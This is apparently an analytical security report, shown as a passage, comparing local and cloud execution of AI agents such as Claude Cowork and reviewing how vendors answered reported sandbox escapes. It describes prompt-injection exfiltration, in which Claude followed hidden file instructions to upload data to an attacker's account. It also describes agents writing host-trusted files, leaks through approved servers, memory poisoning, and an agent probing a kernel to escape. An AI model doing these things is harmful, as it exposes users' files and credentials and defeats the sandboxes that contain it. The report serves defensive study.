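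The second assumption is closer to how prompt injection works, but it also supposes that one escape exposes everyone on the server. A second sandbox around each VM's hypervisor process makes that less likely, and giving each customer a separate server prevents it. Each victim may also lose more from an escape on a laptop, which may hold years of documents and the keys to other systems, than from one on a server, which may hold only the files and temporary credentials of current sessions.

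#### How quickly people install fixes

A 7-day half-life for laptops is realistic for some businesses. SecurityBrief Asia's *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks* (2026) reports data from the security company Acronis showing that small and midsize businesses took a median of 7.7 days to install Microsoft patches. The slowest 10% of installations took 38.6 days. With a 7.7-day half-life, the formula predicts that 10% of machines would still be unpatched after about 26 days, so it underestimates how long the slowest ones take.

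The difference can be much larger. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion records of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. In 2025, 63% of vulnerable machines were still unpatched a week after the US government added a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and 12% after 90 days. For one flaw, Spring4Shell, the average repair time was 5.4 times the median, compared with 1.44 times in the formula. At Spring4Shell's ratio, a median of 7 days would mean an average exposure of about 38 days. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from these findings, but the Acronis data also show a long tail.

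The Cowork guest might be updated sooner than this, because the application updates itself. The 7-day figure applies more closely to macOS and Windows updates than to a new guest kernel the vendor has already released.

The 1-day half-life for servers is ambitious. A US government directive, BOD 26-04, recommends patching within three days in the most urgent cases, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*. With a 1-day half-life, an eighth of the servers would still be exposed after three days. Many organizations are far slower. Qualys found a median of 530 days to patch a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between servers. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* cites a median of 43 days to patch from Verizon's 2026 data breach report, up from 32 the year before. If the cloud provider in the example had a 43-day half-life, its 1,000 users would accumulate about 62,000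 exposed user-days, six times as many as the laptops.

The formula also counts exposure only from when the fix is available to everyone. If attackers had known about the flaw for 30 days before that, each group would gain another 30,000 user-days. The totals would be about 40,100 and 31,400, so the cloud's faster patching, which helps most against published flaws, would reduce exposure by a much smaller share.

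### What local execution does better

Some users have good reasons to accept the extra exposure. The government version of Claude stores conversations on the user's computer and keeps no copy of the user's workspace on a server. Requests to the model still leave the computer, along with any part of a document that the model needs to read, but Anthropic's service records only details about each request and does not keep its content. In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process every local file that the agent opens.

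A laptop also isn't shared with other customers. An attacker who rents time on a shared cloud service can run hostile code next to other people's sandboxes without deceiving any of them. To attack the same people on their laptops, the attacker has to get hostile instructions or code to each computer.

Local agents can also work with programs that exist only on the user's machine or inside a company's network, such as a database of suppliers. Cowork's local tool servers do not run in cloud sessions. Anthropic notes that local tools also have a security advantage, because a company can read a tool's code and keep using the version it has checked, while the operator of a remote tool can change it after the company has approved it.

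Local execution is easiest to justify for organizations that must keep their computers off the internet. With the offline installer, Cowork needs no outside connection except to the company that runs the model. The organization then has to deliver every update itself, including each new kernel for the guest.

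## How have vendors responded to reported escapes?

A vendor that learns of an escape from its sandbox has to decide whether to fix the flaw and whether to warn users. If it runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, it also has to decide whether to reward the report. In 2026 vendors often took some of these steps but not others. Anthropic fixed one flaw without warning users, and Google accepted two reports as valid but lowered their severity and did not patch the flaws.

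| Reported problem | Vendor's answer | Fix | Public identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedRoot, a way out of Cowork's VM on a Mac | Anthropic closed the report as "informative" | No direct fix reported | Only the Linux kernel's CVE |
| Armadin's way into Cowork's VM on Windows | Anthropic rejected the report | None reported | None reported |
| Unverified guest image in Cowork on a Mac | No reply, according to the group that reported it | None confirmed | CVE-2026-7574, from the same group |
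| Hostname flaw in Claude Code's outbound filter | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate | Version 2.1.88, by Anthropic's account | None |
| Project hooks in Cursor | Cursor accepted the report | Version 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-48124 |
| "Safe" Git command in Codex | OpenAI accepted the report and paid a bounty | Version 0.95.0 | CVE pending on 20 July |
| Two flaws in Google's Antigravity | Google accepted the reports but lowered their severity | None as of July | None listed |
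| Terrarium, Cohere's code sandbox | Cohere released a final version | Version 1.0.1 | CVE-2026-5752, from CERT/CC |

None of these problems was in a hypervisor. SharedRoot combined a guest kernel flaw with a design mistake, and the others were mistakes in the agent's own software or in the sandbox code around it.

### Two reports that Anthropic turned down

According to Accomplish AI, Anthropic labelled the SharedRoot report "informative" because the kernel flaw fell within a 30-day window for new vulnerabilities and the rest of the report concerned extra hardening. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty programme, uses that label for reports that are useful but do not call for a fix.

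Anthropic's bounty policy already included this window when the kernel project published the flaw. The policy, updated on 7 May, excludes "widely publicized" zero-days from rewards if they have no patch or have had one for less than 30 days. Without such a rule, people could watch for Linux announcements and report the same flaws to every company that uses Linux. Each company would then pay for something it was about to learn anyway.

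Whether the 30-day window covered SharedRoot depends on whose patch starts it, which the policy does not specify. The kernel project published the CVE on 16 June, with a fix already available. If Anthropic counted from that date, the window ended on 16 July, before Accomplish AI went public on 23 July. If it counted from 10 July, when Ubuntu's engineers posted their own fixes, the window ran until 9 August. Under a separate rule, Anthropic considers public zero-days case by case if their official patch is less than 7 days old. All the exclusions are at Anthropic's discretion, so it could have accepted the report even inside the window.

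The rule only determines whether Anthropic owes a bounty. A kernel flaw is no less dangerous during the first 30 days after its fix, and Cowork's users still depended on Anthropic for a repaired guest kernel.

The hardening argument is stronger, because the share was harmless until an attacker became root in the guest. An engineer could reasonably call a narrower share a second layer of protection.

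An agent sandbox, though, has to hold even if the guest fails. Anthropic had said it aimed to "set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. By that standard, the share was part of the boundary, and narrowing it would have counted as a fix.

Anthropic's two reasons also depend on judging the two parts of the attack separately. Anthropic did not count the kernel flaw because it was new, or the share because it was harmless without a kernel flaw, but together they let the agent read and write the user's files. The bounty policy allows researchers to combine several flaws in one report when necessary to demonstrate the harm.

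According to SiliconANGLE, Armadin reported its attack on 20 March, and Anthropic replied on 24 March that the report did not qualify because the attacker must already be running code on the host. This is a stronger reason than either of those given for SharedRoot, because an attacker running code on the host can already open the user's documents. The same reason could not have excluded SharedRoot, which begins inside the guest.

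The 30-day window cited in response to SharedRoot doesn't apply to Armadin's report, because Armadin used no kernel flaw. The hardening argument fits Armadin's report better than it fits SharedRoot, because stricter checks on requests to the VM would mostly hinder an attacker who already has the user's rights.

Anthropic had tried to keep other local programs out of the VM by checking signatures, and Armadin got past that check, so Anthropic could have accepted the report as a minor flaw.

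Armadin confirmed the attack on version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop for Windows. Other researchers were testing version 1.1617.0 on a Mac in mid-April. If the Windows and Mac editions share a numbering scheme, the attack still worked on a version that Anthropic released after rejecting the report.

### Did Anthropic repair the local version?

News reports disagree on whether Anthropic patched SharedRoot, and much of the disagreement goes back to one article in The Hacker News. A passage that the blogger Victor Wynne quotes in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork* first describes users as affected before the flaw was "patched", then reports that Anthropic closed the case without issuing a fix. 9to5Mac repeated the first statement and The Next Web the second. TechRadar called the flaw "partially mitigated", while Techzine referred to people who had used Cowork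 locally before "Anthropic's update".

"Patched" could refer to the Linux kernel fix in June or to Cowork's move to the cloud by default. Neither change fixes the virtual machine on a Mac that still runs Cowork locally, and the coverage identifies no local version with a new kernel or a narrower file share. ThreatCluster's *SharedRoot Vulnerability Allows Claude Cowork AI to Escape Sandbox on macOS* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, states that Anthropic issued no patch and assumed users would move to the cloud.

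An ordinary update may since have replaced the guest's kernel or reduced what the host shares with the guest. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic has fixed sandbox flaws without announcing them.

### Fixed without a warning

In May 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described two flaws in Claude Code's outbound filter. Neither involved a kernel or a hypervisor.

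The filter misread a setting meant to block all traffic and allowed everything instead (CVE-2025-66479), so people who chose the strictest setting had no network protection. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, 37 days after making the sandbox generally available. The Register's *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) credits Guan with the discovery, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits another researcher.

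The other flaw, which Guan did find, was that the filter and the operating system could interpret the same specially prepared hostname differently, so the filter approved one destination and the operating system connected to another. To exploit this, an attacker needed code running in the sandbox, perhaps through prompt injection, and a user who had approved a family of addresses with a wildcard. The attacker could then send out anything the sandbox could read, including passwords and access keys.

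Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found this flaw itself, published the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan filed his report on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate. Guan considers versions before 2.1.90 vulnerable, so 2.1.90 is the first version that is safe by both accounts.

Guan does not dispute Anthropic's dates, but he complains that users received no advisory, no CVE and no changelog entry. He told Lyons, "Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one," because people with a broken sandbox believe they are protected. His claim is too strong as a general rule, since a sandbox with a faulty network filter can still protect the user's files. His argument is more convincing for people who gave Claude Code access to valuable credentials because they trusted the filter.

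Anthropic replied that "anyone can view" the fix in the public repository. But few users read the code of a library inside a product they use, and attackers have more reason to. An automatic update may protect users from then on, but unless they learn of the flaw, they won't know to replace keys that may have leaked during the previous five months.

The November flaw did receive a CVE, but for sandbox-runtime, the library that contains the filter. Guan asked for another for Claude Code. According to Lyons, Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library." That is technically correct, and Anthropic also maintains the library. But a company that knows its staff use Claude Code and has never heard of sandbox-runtime could easily miss the entry when it checks its software against a list of CVEs.

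Closing Guan's report as a duplicate was consistent with the bounty policy, which rewards only the first report of a flaw. In the same policy, Anthropic warns researchers that it is working on a broad fix for ways to run commands without Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covers them. A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay twice for one discovery, but it still has to tell users about the flaw.

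Other vendors also fix flaws without assigning CVEs. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat presentation, reports 15 command-injection flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and Microsoft's Copilot for VS Code. Such flaws let an attacker make a tool run an unintended command. Only two of the 15 received CVEs, and both were among the four in Claude Code. These flaws differ from VM escapes, but the count suggests that Anthropic was more willing than its competitors to assign CVEs to them.

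Anthropic also reports flaws that its models find in other people's software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of patches for 629 of them, and its public ledger listed 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's filter.

### Similar flaws, different answers

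*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) has the most useful set of cases for comparing vendors. Its seven findings, from researchers at Pillar Security, cover Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. In almost every case, a trusted program outside the sandbox ran or relied on something the agent was allowed to write.

Four of the findings affected Cursor, and the researchers list all four as fixed. By 20 July, one had a CVE, another had one pending, and two had only advisories on GitHub. In the flaw with the CVE, Cursor ran hooks, which are commands in a project's settings file, without asking the user. A hostile project or the agent itself could write that file and so run commands on the host with the user's rights. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124* lists a severity score of 8.5.

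GitHub reserved the CVE on 20 May and published it on 15 June, according to GCVE (2026). Cohen and colleagues began publishing their detailed accounts in July, so Cursor's users had about five weeks' public warning to install the new version before the details appeared.

OpenAI also fixed a high-severity bug in Codex, in version 0.95.0, and paid a bounty for the report. Codex had let the agent run a particular Git command without approval because the command normally only displays information. Some of the command's options could do more, but Codex checked only its name.

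Google classified both Antigravity findings as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Google praised the reports' quality. It did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the technology site Neowin.

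Having to deceive a user makes an attack harder. But developers regularly download strangers' projects, and hidden instructions in them are one of the main reasons to sandbox a coding agent. In one of the Antigravity findings, the agent wrote a task file that the host later ran automatically. This closely resembles the hooks flaw in Cursor, but Cursor's flaw received a fix and a CVE.

Anthropic takes a third position in its bounty policy. Users can let Claude Code edit every file in the current folder without asking, and other software may then run some of those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and holds the user who turned on the setting responsible. Because the policy is public, researchers can at least learn of this limit before spending weeks on a report. But users can sensibly accept this responsibility only if they know which files the editor, Git and other tools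 will run, and Cohen and colleagues found cases that the makers of those products had missed.

Pillar's researchers argue that an agent can do damage through anything it can write that the host later trusts. Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers from agent to host, so it benefits from a broad definition of the problem. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Pillar calls the findings a fundamental trust issue rather than a classic sandbox escape. The distinction matters little to users, because in both cases the agent causes a program to run outside the sandbox.

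### When the CVE comes from someone else

A flaw can receive a CVE identifier even if the vendor rejects or ignores the report, because the CVE programme authorizes many organizations to assign identifiers, including some groups of independent researchers. One such group, Austin Hackers Anonymous, assigned CVE-2026-7574 to Cowork's failure to verify its guest image on the Mac.

Austin Hackers Anonymous says it told Anthropic about the flaw on 3 May and received no response (*CVE-2026-7574*, 2026). Todd Manning, who found the flaw, spoke about it at a conference on 21 June, and the group published its advisory two days later. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks researchers not to publish until it has confirmed in writing. The group does not say which channel it used, so its report may never have reached the team that handles bounties.

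This flaw has the same precondition as Armadin's attack. Anthropic rejected Armadin's report because of that precondition, while Austin Hackers Anonymous rated its own finding 8.7 out of 10. The group argued that the altered guest keeps running the attacker's code until an application update replaces the image. This is a fair reply to the claim that such an attacker gains nothing new, although malware has other ways to survive a restart.

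Users could learn of the flaw from the CVE, but not whether Anthropic had fixed it. Rapid7 lists no advisory from Anthropic and advises people to install a version later than 1.2278.0, which is only the newest version in which the group confirmed the flaw.

#### Terrarium's last release

Terrarium is an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere for running Python code, typically inside a container. A flaw in Terrarium, CVE-2026-5752, let sandboxed code reach objects belonging to the program that ran the sandbox and then execute commands as root. That program runs inside the container, although some descriptions call it the "host" process. An attacker would therefore need another weakness to reach the real host, but could already reach the other services on the container's network.

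The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosures, notified Cohere on 19 February. It published the CVE on 14 April with a severity of 9.3, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026). Early coverage, such as BeyondMachines' *Critical unpatched sandbox escape in Cohere AI Terrarium allows root code execution*, warned that nobody maintained the project anymore and a patch was unlikely.

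Cohere then released a fix. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), as revised on 24 April, lists version 1.0.1 as both the fix and the final release. Cohere archived the project and planned a notice telling users to upgrade or switch to an alternative. Terrarium will receive no further fixes, so upgrading only gives users time to replace it.

Public records conflict on whether version 1.0.1 fixes the flaw. CERT/CC tells people to install that version, but CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026) reproduces a CVE record that lists it as affected. Security software that relies on this record could warn people about the recommended version.

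### What a severity score leaves out

Severity scores for sandbox flaws depend on a question that vendors and researchers dispute. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the scorer has to decide whether an attack on one component can harm another that has its own security controls, and the score is higher if it can.

Austin Hackers Anonymous scored the flaw in Cowork's guest image as crossing a security boundary. Without that judgment, the same formula would lower the score from 8.7 to 7.3, and Terrarium's from 9.3 to 8.4. A vendor that does not regard the sandbox as a security boundary in a particular situation can therefore reach a lower score without disputing any fact about the attack. Cursor's 8.5 is not directly comparable because it comes from version 4.0 of the scoring system, which uses a different formula.

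A severity score also does not measure how likely an attack is. The record that CIRCL reproduces includes a forecast from 30 September that gave the Terrarium flaw about a 0.2% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, lower than almost nine in ten other flaws. Google's argument about Antigravity was also about how difficult an attack would be. Difficulty is a good reason to fix flaws that are easier to exploit first, but a weaker reason to leave a flaw unfixed, especially as AI agents get better at carrying out difficult attacks.

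For SharedRoot, the published score of 7.8 belongs to the Linux kernel flaw alone and takes no account of Cowork's writable share.

### Who owns a kernel flaw?

The kernel project considers its work finished once a fix is in the main version of Linux, as Greg KH explained after Copy Fail. Anthropic's bounty programme excludes recent public flaws for at least 30 days. Apple does not supply Cowork's guest kernel. Each position is defensible, but together they can leave a Cowork user with a vulnerable guest and no company that has accepted the report.

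The CVE system does little to close this gap. The CVE record for the kernel flaw behind SharedRoot lists the affected versions of Linux, not the products that contain them. An administrator who searches for vulnerabilities in Claude Desktop may find CVE-2026-7574, which Anthropic did not issue, and miss the kernel flaw. Guan complained of the same problem on a smaller scale with sandbox-runtime, but in that case Anthropic controlled both the library and the product.

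Bounty programmes can add to the confusion when they define their scope by who owns a system. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers internet-facing systems, applications and websites that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, and excludes those third parties control. A Linux guest that Anthropic builds and runs on a customer's Mac does not clearly belong to either group.

A company can instead base the scope on what its product depends on. Google's reward programme for KVM pays for attacks on a part of the Linux kernel that many companies develop, because a flaw there could let one of Google's cloud customers attack another. If Anthropic did the same, it would accept any report in which code in Cowork's guest reaches files that the user did not share, no matter who wrote the faulty component. It could still refuse to pay for the kernel flaw by itself.

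## What does moving execution to the cloud fix, and what does it leave open?

If an agent's code runs on the vendor's servers, a sandbox escape reaches one of those servers, not the user's computer. But the agent usually still needs the user's files, browser and online accounts, and an attacker who misleads the agent can misuse that access without escaping the sandbox. The servers also depend on kernels and network filters that can fail. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a kernel flaw and a network filter flaw that affected Vercel, which sells cloud sandboxes to software developers.

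### When Cowork moved, and what still runs locally

On 7 July 2026, 16 days before SharedRoot became public, Anthropic announced that Cowork would run in the cloud. The announcement, *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, presents the change as a convenience and gives no security reason for it. Claude could keep working after the user closed the laptop, scheduled tasks no longer needed a device to be online, and Claude could send questions that only the user could answer to their phone. People who could not install a desktop application could use Cowork for the first time.

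The rollout began with a beta for subscribers to Max, one of Anthropic's plans for individuals. Anthropic did not mention a default in the announcement, but now states in its architecture overview that Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default.

Some sessions still run locally. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks and scheduled tasks that the user started on the device before 6 October 2026 run this way. Someone who set up a weekly invoice task in September may still be running the agent's code in a local VM, which needs kernel updates. Team and Enterprise customers that already use the desktop application can keep running local sessions, and their administrators can turn cloud sessions off.

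Users who can run Cowork either locally or in the cloud choose one when they start a session and cannot move the session afterwards. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, users with the new interface, which combines chat and Cowork, cannot choose to run tasks locally.

### Inside a cloud session

Suppose a user gives the invoice task to a cloud session. From Anthropic's description, the session works like this:

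1. Anthropic's servers create a new sandbox. It contains both the agent loop and the code that Claude writes, and it shares no state with other sandboxes.
2. The sandbox receives tokens that work only for this session and expire within hours.
3. If the code contacts the internet, its traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved destinations. The code cannot change the proxy's settings or go around it.
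4. If Claude needs a service that the user has connected, such as email, Anthropic's servers make the request. The token that gives access to the user's email never enters the sandbox.
5. When the session ends, the servers destroy the sandbox. The finished spreadsheet stays in the user's Claude account, but Claude's working files disappear.

Moving execution to the cloud puts the outbound filter in a clearly better position. An attacker with root in the local guest may be able to turn the filter off, but root in a cloud sandbox gives no control over the proxy that does the filtering.

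Credential handling also limits what an attacker can steal. Hostile code might copy the session's own tokens, but these soon stop working, while a stolen token for the user's email could be useful for much longer.

Anthropic blocks connections from the sandbox to private network addresses and to its own internal systems. It also blocks the addresses where a cloud server can look up information about itself, sometimes including login details. Enterprise customers start with no network access. That is the safest setting, but it would stop the invoice agent from downloading a library to read an unusual format.

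Anthropic's overview does not name the software that isolates these sandboxes. The company uses gVisor for code in claude.ai, but Cowork's cloud sessions may use something else. Customers therefore cannot tell from the overview whether a particular kernel or hypervisor flaw affects them.

### Escape routes that this closes

SharedRoot worked because the guest had a writable share of the Mac's whole file system. A cloud sandbox runs on a different computer and has no such share, so root in the sandbox gives no direct access to the user's disk. The agent's code also cannot exploit a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, because it no longer runs on that hypervisor.

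Other programs on the user's computer also lose their access to the guest. Malicious software on a Mac could alter Cowork's local guest (CVE-2026-7574), but it cannot alter a sandbox that Anthropic builds on its own servers. Armadin's attack on Windows would not reach a cloud session. The background service it used comes with Claude Desktop, though, so it may still be on the computer of a user who moves to the cloud but keeps the application.

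### The way back to the user's computer

If the invoices are on a laptop, a cloud session needs a connection to that laptop. The session sends its requests through Anthropic's servers to the Claude Desktop app. Anthropic says the app allows access only to folders the user has connected, and that each request must pass a check against the user's permissions. If the app is closed or offline, the session keeps running but cannot reach the laptop.

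Anthropic lists four things on the user's computer that a cloud session can use through the application.

| What the session can use | What a misled agent could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Connected folders | Read private files or change them | The user's choice of folders and permissions |
| Browser | Act on websites where the user is logged in | Restrictions on websites, and the user's supervision |
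| Computer use | Click and type in programs the user has open | The user's supervision, or closing the desktop application |
| Local tool servers | Misuse whatever the tools can reach, such as a company database | Permission checks, or an administrator who disables the servers |

None of these actions requires a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. Hidden text in an invoice might be enough if Claude followed it. The agent could also leave a settings file in a connected project folder, as in the Cursor case. A code editor that later ran the file would start a program on the user's computer, even though the agent was running in a data centre.

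Local tool servers run on the user's computer, but a cloud session can send them requests through the desktop application. Anthropic's statement that they "don't run in sessions in the cloud" can therefore give the wrong impression. If administrators disable the servers on company computers, cloud sessions have only the file tools, which work only in connected folders.

The cloud design also runs the agent loop in the same sandbox as the code that Claude writes, as the first version of Cowork did. If hostile code took over the whole sandbox, it might send requests to the user's computer while posing as the agent. The desktop application's checks would then be the main protection for the user's files. Anthropic does not describe any separation between the loop and the code within the sandbox, so it is hard to judge how likely this is.

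Users may also supervise a cloud session less closely, since they can leave while it runs. In its announcement, Anthropic promised that "nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." But one of its settings for organizations lets employees run cloud sessions without approving each action. Administrators can instead require a new approval every time Claude uses a tool that needs permission.

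If the desktop application is open on an unattended laptop, a misled agent could use the browser there. Closing the application prevents this, and a task that needs only files in the user's online accounts can continue while it is closed.

### How files left through an approved address

An attacker can steal files without escaping the sandbox. In one case, Claude, running in the local version of Cowork, followed instructions hidden in a user's file and uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

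The upload went through Anthropic's Files API, a service that lets programs store files in an Anthropic account. According to Anthropic, the outbound filter checked only the destination, but the attacker's access key determined which account received the files.

The attack needed no kernel or hypervisor flaw, because the user had given Claude permission to read every file the attack took. The filter's designers had treated an approved address as a safe place to send data. Anthropic now recommends treating approval of an address as permission to use everything available there. A company that approves a file-sharing site so an agent can download a template may also be letting it upload documents there.

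Anthropic's fix was the proxy inside the VM, which rejects requests to Anthropic's service that don't carry the VM's own token. The proxy also removes the option to have Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, which could have been a way around the filter.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the VM, where guest root can reach it, because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. The cloud design could avoid this weakness, because Anthropic runs both the sandbox and a proxy outside it, and that proxy could check which session sent each request. In its overview, Anthropic says that the outside proxy limits destinations but does not mention a check on keys.

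Checking the token protects only one address. An attacker could send stolen files in the same way to any other approved service where they can open an account. Connected services create a similar risk even though their tokens stay outside the sandbox, because an attacker who cannot steal the user's email token may still get Claude to send an email.

Such a theft is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic warns that the log would record only a successful, authorized request. It therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although it accepts that this slows the agent down and will miss some attacks.

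### Cloud hosts have kernels too

Vercel Sandbox runs code for many customers, including code that AI agents write. Each customer's code runs in a Linux container inside its own Firecracker microVM, on servers that Vercel rents from Amazon. Vercel (2026) assumes that hostile code already has root in the container and full control of the microVM's kernel. The company relies on the microVM to protect the host, and on a firewall outside the microVM to control the network.

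From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break either protection, offering up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total. The highest reward was for reading or changing another customer's data. Crashing another customer's sandbox also counted, but escaping only from the container into the guest did not. Researchers had to demonstrate the effect on a working sandbox.

Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested the same product with an openly available AI model that had no safeguards. The model did not escape, but it studied the guest's kernel, built its own VM for experiments and wrote a program to search for bugs.

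#### A flaw in the host's networking code

The contest led to the discovery of a critical Linux flaw, which Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai named PwnEscape. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) confirms that the kernel's maintainers assigned its identifier, CVE-2026-99999, although the number looks like a placeholder. The maintainers gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3.

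The error was a missing check on information that comes with network packets, including details of the checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. The host's kernel may have to process some of this information when a guest sends a packet. An attacker with code running in a guest could use the error to read the host's memory, crash the host or run code on it as root.

According to The Hacker News, Vercel confirmed that the memory leak worked on its live service, where each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory. Yibelo crashed the host and ran code on it only on his own machines, set up to resemble Vercel's. Vercel said nobody in the contest had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. There was no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

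The fix makes the kernel check the checksum details in five places in the networking code before acting on them. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, who wrote the fix, called it "a defence in depth measure" and distinguished it from a fuller check on packets as they enter the kernel. Operators have to install the fix on the host, because updating a customer's guest kernel would not remove the error.

#### Was it a KVM flaw?

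Early reports placed the flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs VMs. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, who announced "a KVM 0day" on 3 October. At that point the public had no CVE number or technical description to check.

The later accounts correct this. Yibelo calls the attack a "KVM escape" in the title of *PwnEscape* because the attacker escapes from a VM running on KVM, but he explains that the flaw was in Linux networking, not the hypervisor.

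Operators can block Januscape by turning off nested virtualization, but this does not repair the networking code. A smaller hypervisor such as Firecracker also has limits. It gives the guest very few devices, but one is a network card, and the host's kernel still has to handle the guest's packets.

In August, the AI agent that Trail of Bits tested crashed a Firecracker host but did not escape. In November, Yibelo reported in *Firecracker VM Escape* that he had used CVE-2026-99999 to run code as root on a Firecracker host. The attack began with a flaw in the kernel underneath Firecracker, so Firecracker's small size did not prevent it.

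AI also helped find the flaw. Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the results on their own systems. They found the original error within three days. This suggests that cloud providers should expect attackers to search host kernels with similar help, although no agent escaped by itself in this case.

#### Fixing many hosts at once

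According to Yibelo, Vercel identified other affected providers and warned them. The kernel's security team did not warn Linux distributions about Copy Fail. Private notice can help large cloud companies prepare before attackers learn of a flaw, but someone who runs VMs on one office server probably has to wait for the public announcement.

Providers will have many more kernel fixes to install. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported on 4 November that an automated system had found 948 ways for an ordinary Linux user to gain higher privileges and written a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw.

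As with pedit COW, the danger of each flaw depends on where the faulty kernel runs. Inside one of Vercel's microVMs, such a flaw would usually give the attacker only root in the guest, which Vercel already assumes the attacker has.

### A filter outside the sandbox can still leak

On 12 October the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter, the other half of Vercel's design. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could send data to an attacker without contacting the attacker's server directly.

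The method relied on digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to one another. The agent sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted a server the attacker controlled and sent the data with the request. Vercel's filter had allowed only the connection to the approved server.

This design problem does not depend on a kernel or hypervisor flaw. It resembles the case where Claude uploaded files to Anthropic, except that here the approved server passed the data on instead of storing it. Vercel enforces its filter on the host, so code in the sandbox cannot switch it off, but that does not help if the filter permits a connection that turns out to be harmful.

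Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule out exploitation. Hoffman presents the finding as a warning about hardened sandboxes in general, but AIR's evidence concerns one product and does not show that Cowork's proxy has the same flaw.

Until there is a fix, customers can reduce the danger by approving fewer destinations and keeping secrets out of the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can add login details to a request after it leaves the microVM, so the code inside never has them. This does not protect documents that the agent needs to read.

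### What running in the cloud adds

#### Other customers on the same hardware

Faster patching does not necessarily mean fewer victims, because one escape on a shared server can reach many customers. An attacker who controlled one VM could crash the host and disrupt every other VM on the server, according to eSecurity Planet's *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems*.

Anthropic keeps the servers for cloud sessions separate from its corporate, research and model-training systems. It also ties each stored record to one organization and account. This protects against mistakes in the storage software, which could show one customer another's files even if every sandbox worked correctly.

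Cloud customers also share the provider's host software, whatever computer they own. A Mac user who moves to a service built on KVM depends on the hosts' Linux kernel, rather than Apple's hypervisor, to contain the agent's code.

#### Files and memory on the vendor's servers

Anthropic says it applies the same commitments to data its servers process in cloud sessions as to other Team and Enterprise data, and does not use it to train Claude. That may satisfy many companies, but not those whose contracts forbid sending documents to an outside processor.

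The user's Claude account also becomes more valuable to attackers, because Anthropic saves sessions and finished files there. Someone who stole the login could look for those files from another computer. If the desktop application were open on the user's computer, the thief might also try to reach the user's connected folders through a new session. Administrators can make this harder by requiring a recent sign-in and a device the organization trusts.

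Moving to the cloud also gives Cowork tasks access to memory, the feature that lets Claude recall information from earlier conversations. Local Cowork sessions do not use memory. Anthropic says cloud tasks and chats can each use what Claude remembers from the other.

An agent's memory could let an attack continue after the servers destroy the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if a prompt injection gets into that memory, the agent will load it again in later sessions. A malicious invoice might then influence next month's work even if the user has deleted it. Anthropic describes this as a growing concern for agents in general and does not report a case in Cowork.

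#### Less for endpoint security software to monitor

Once the agent loop moves to Anthropic's servers, a company's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can no longer monitor it as it could on a laptop. The software may still record what the desktop application does on the laptop when it carries out a request from the cloud.

But EDR software would be unlikely to flag it if Claude uploaded a document through a connected service, because nothing unusual would happen on the laptop.

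### How the risks change

The table compares cloud sessions with the local version of Cowork that SharedRoot affected. Sessions that still run locally keep their existing risks.

| Risk | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A guest kernel flaw opens the user's disk through a broad share | Removed | The cloud sandbox has no direct share of that disk |
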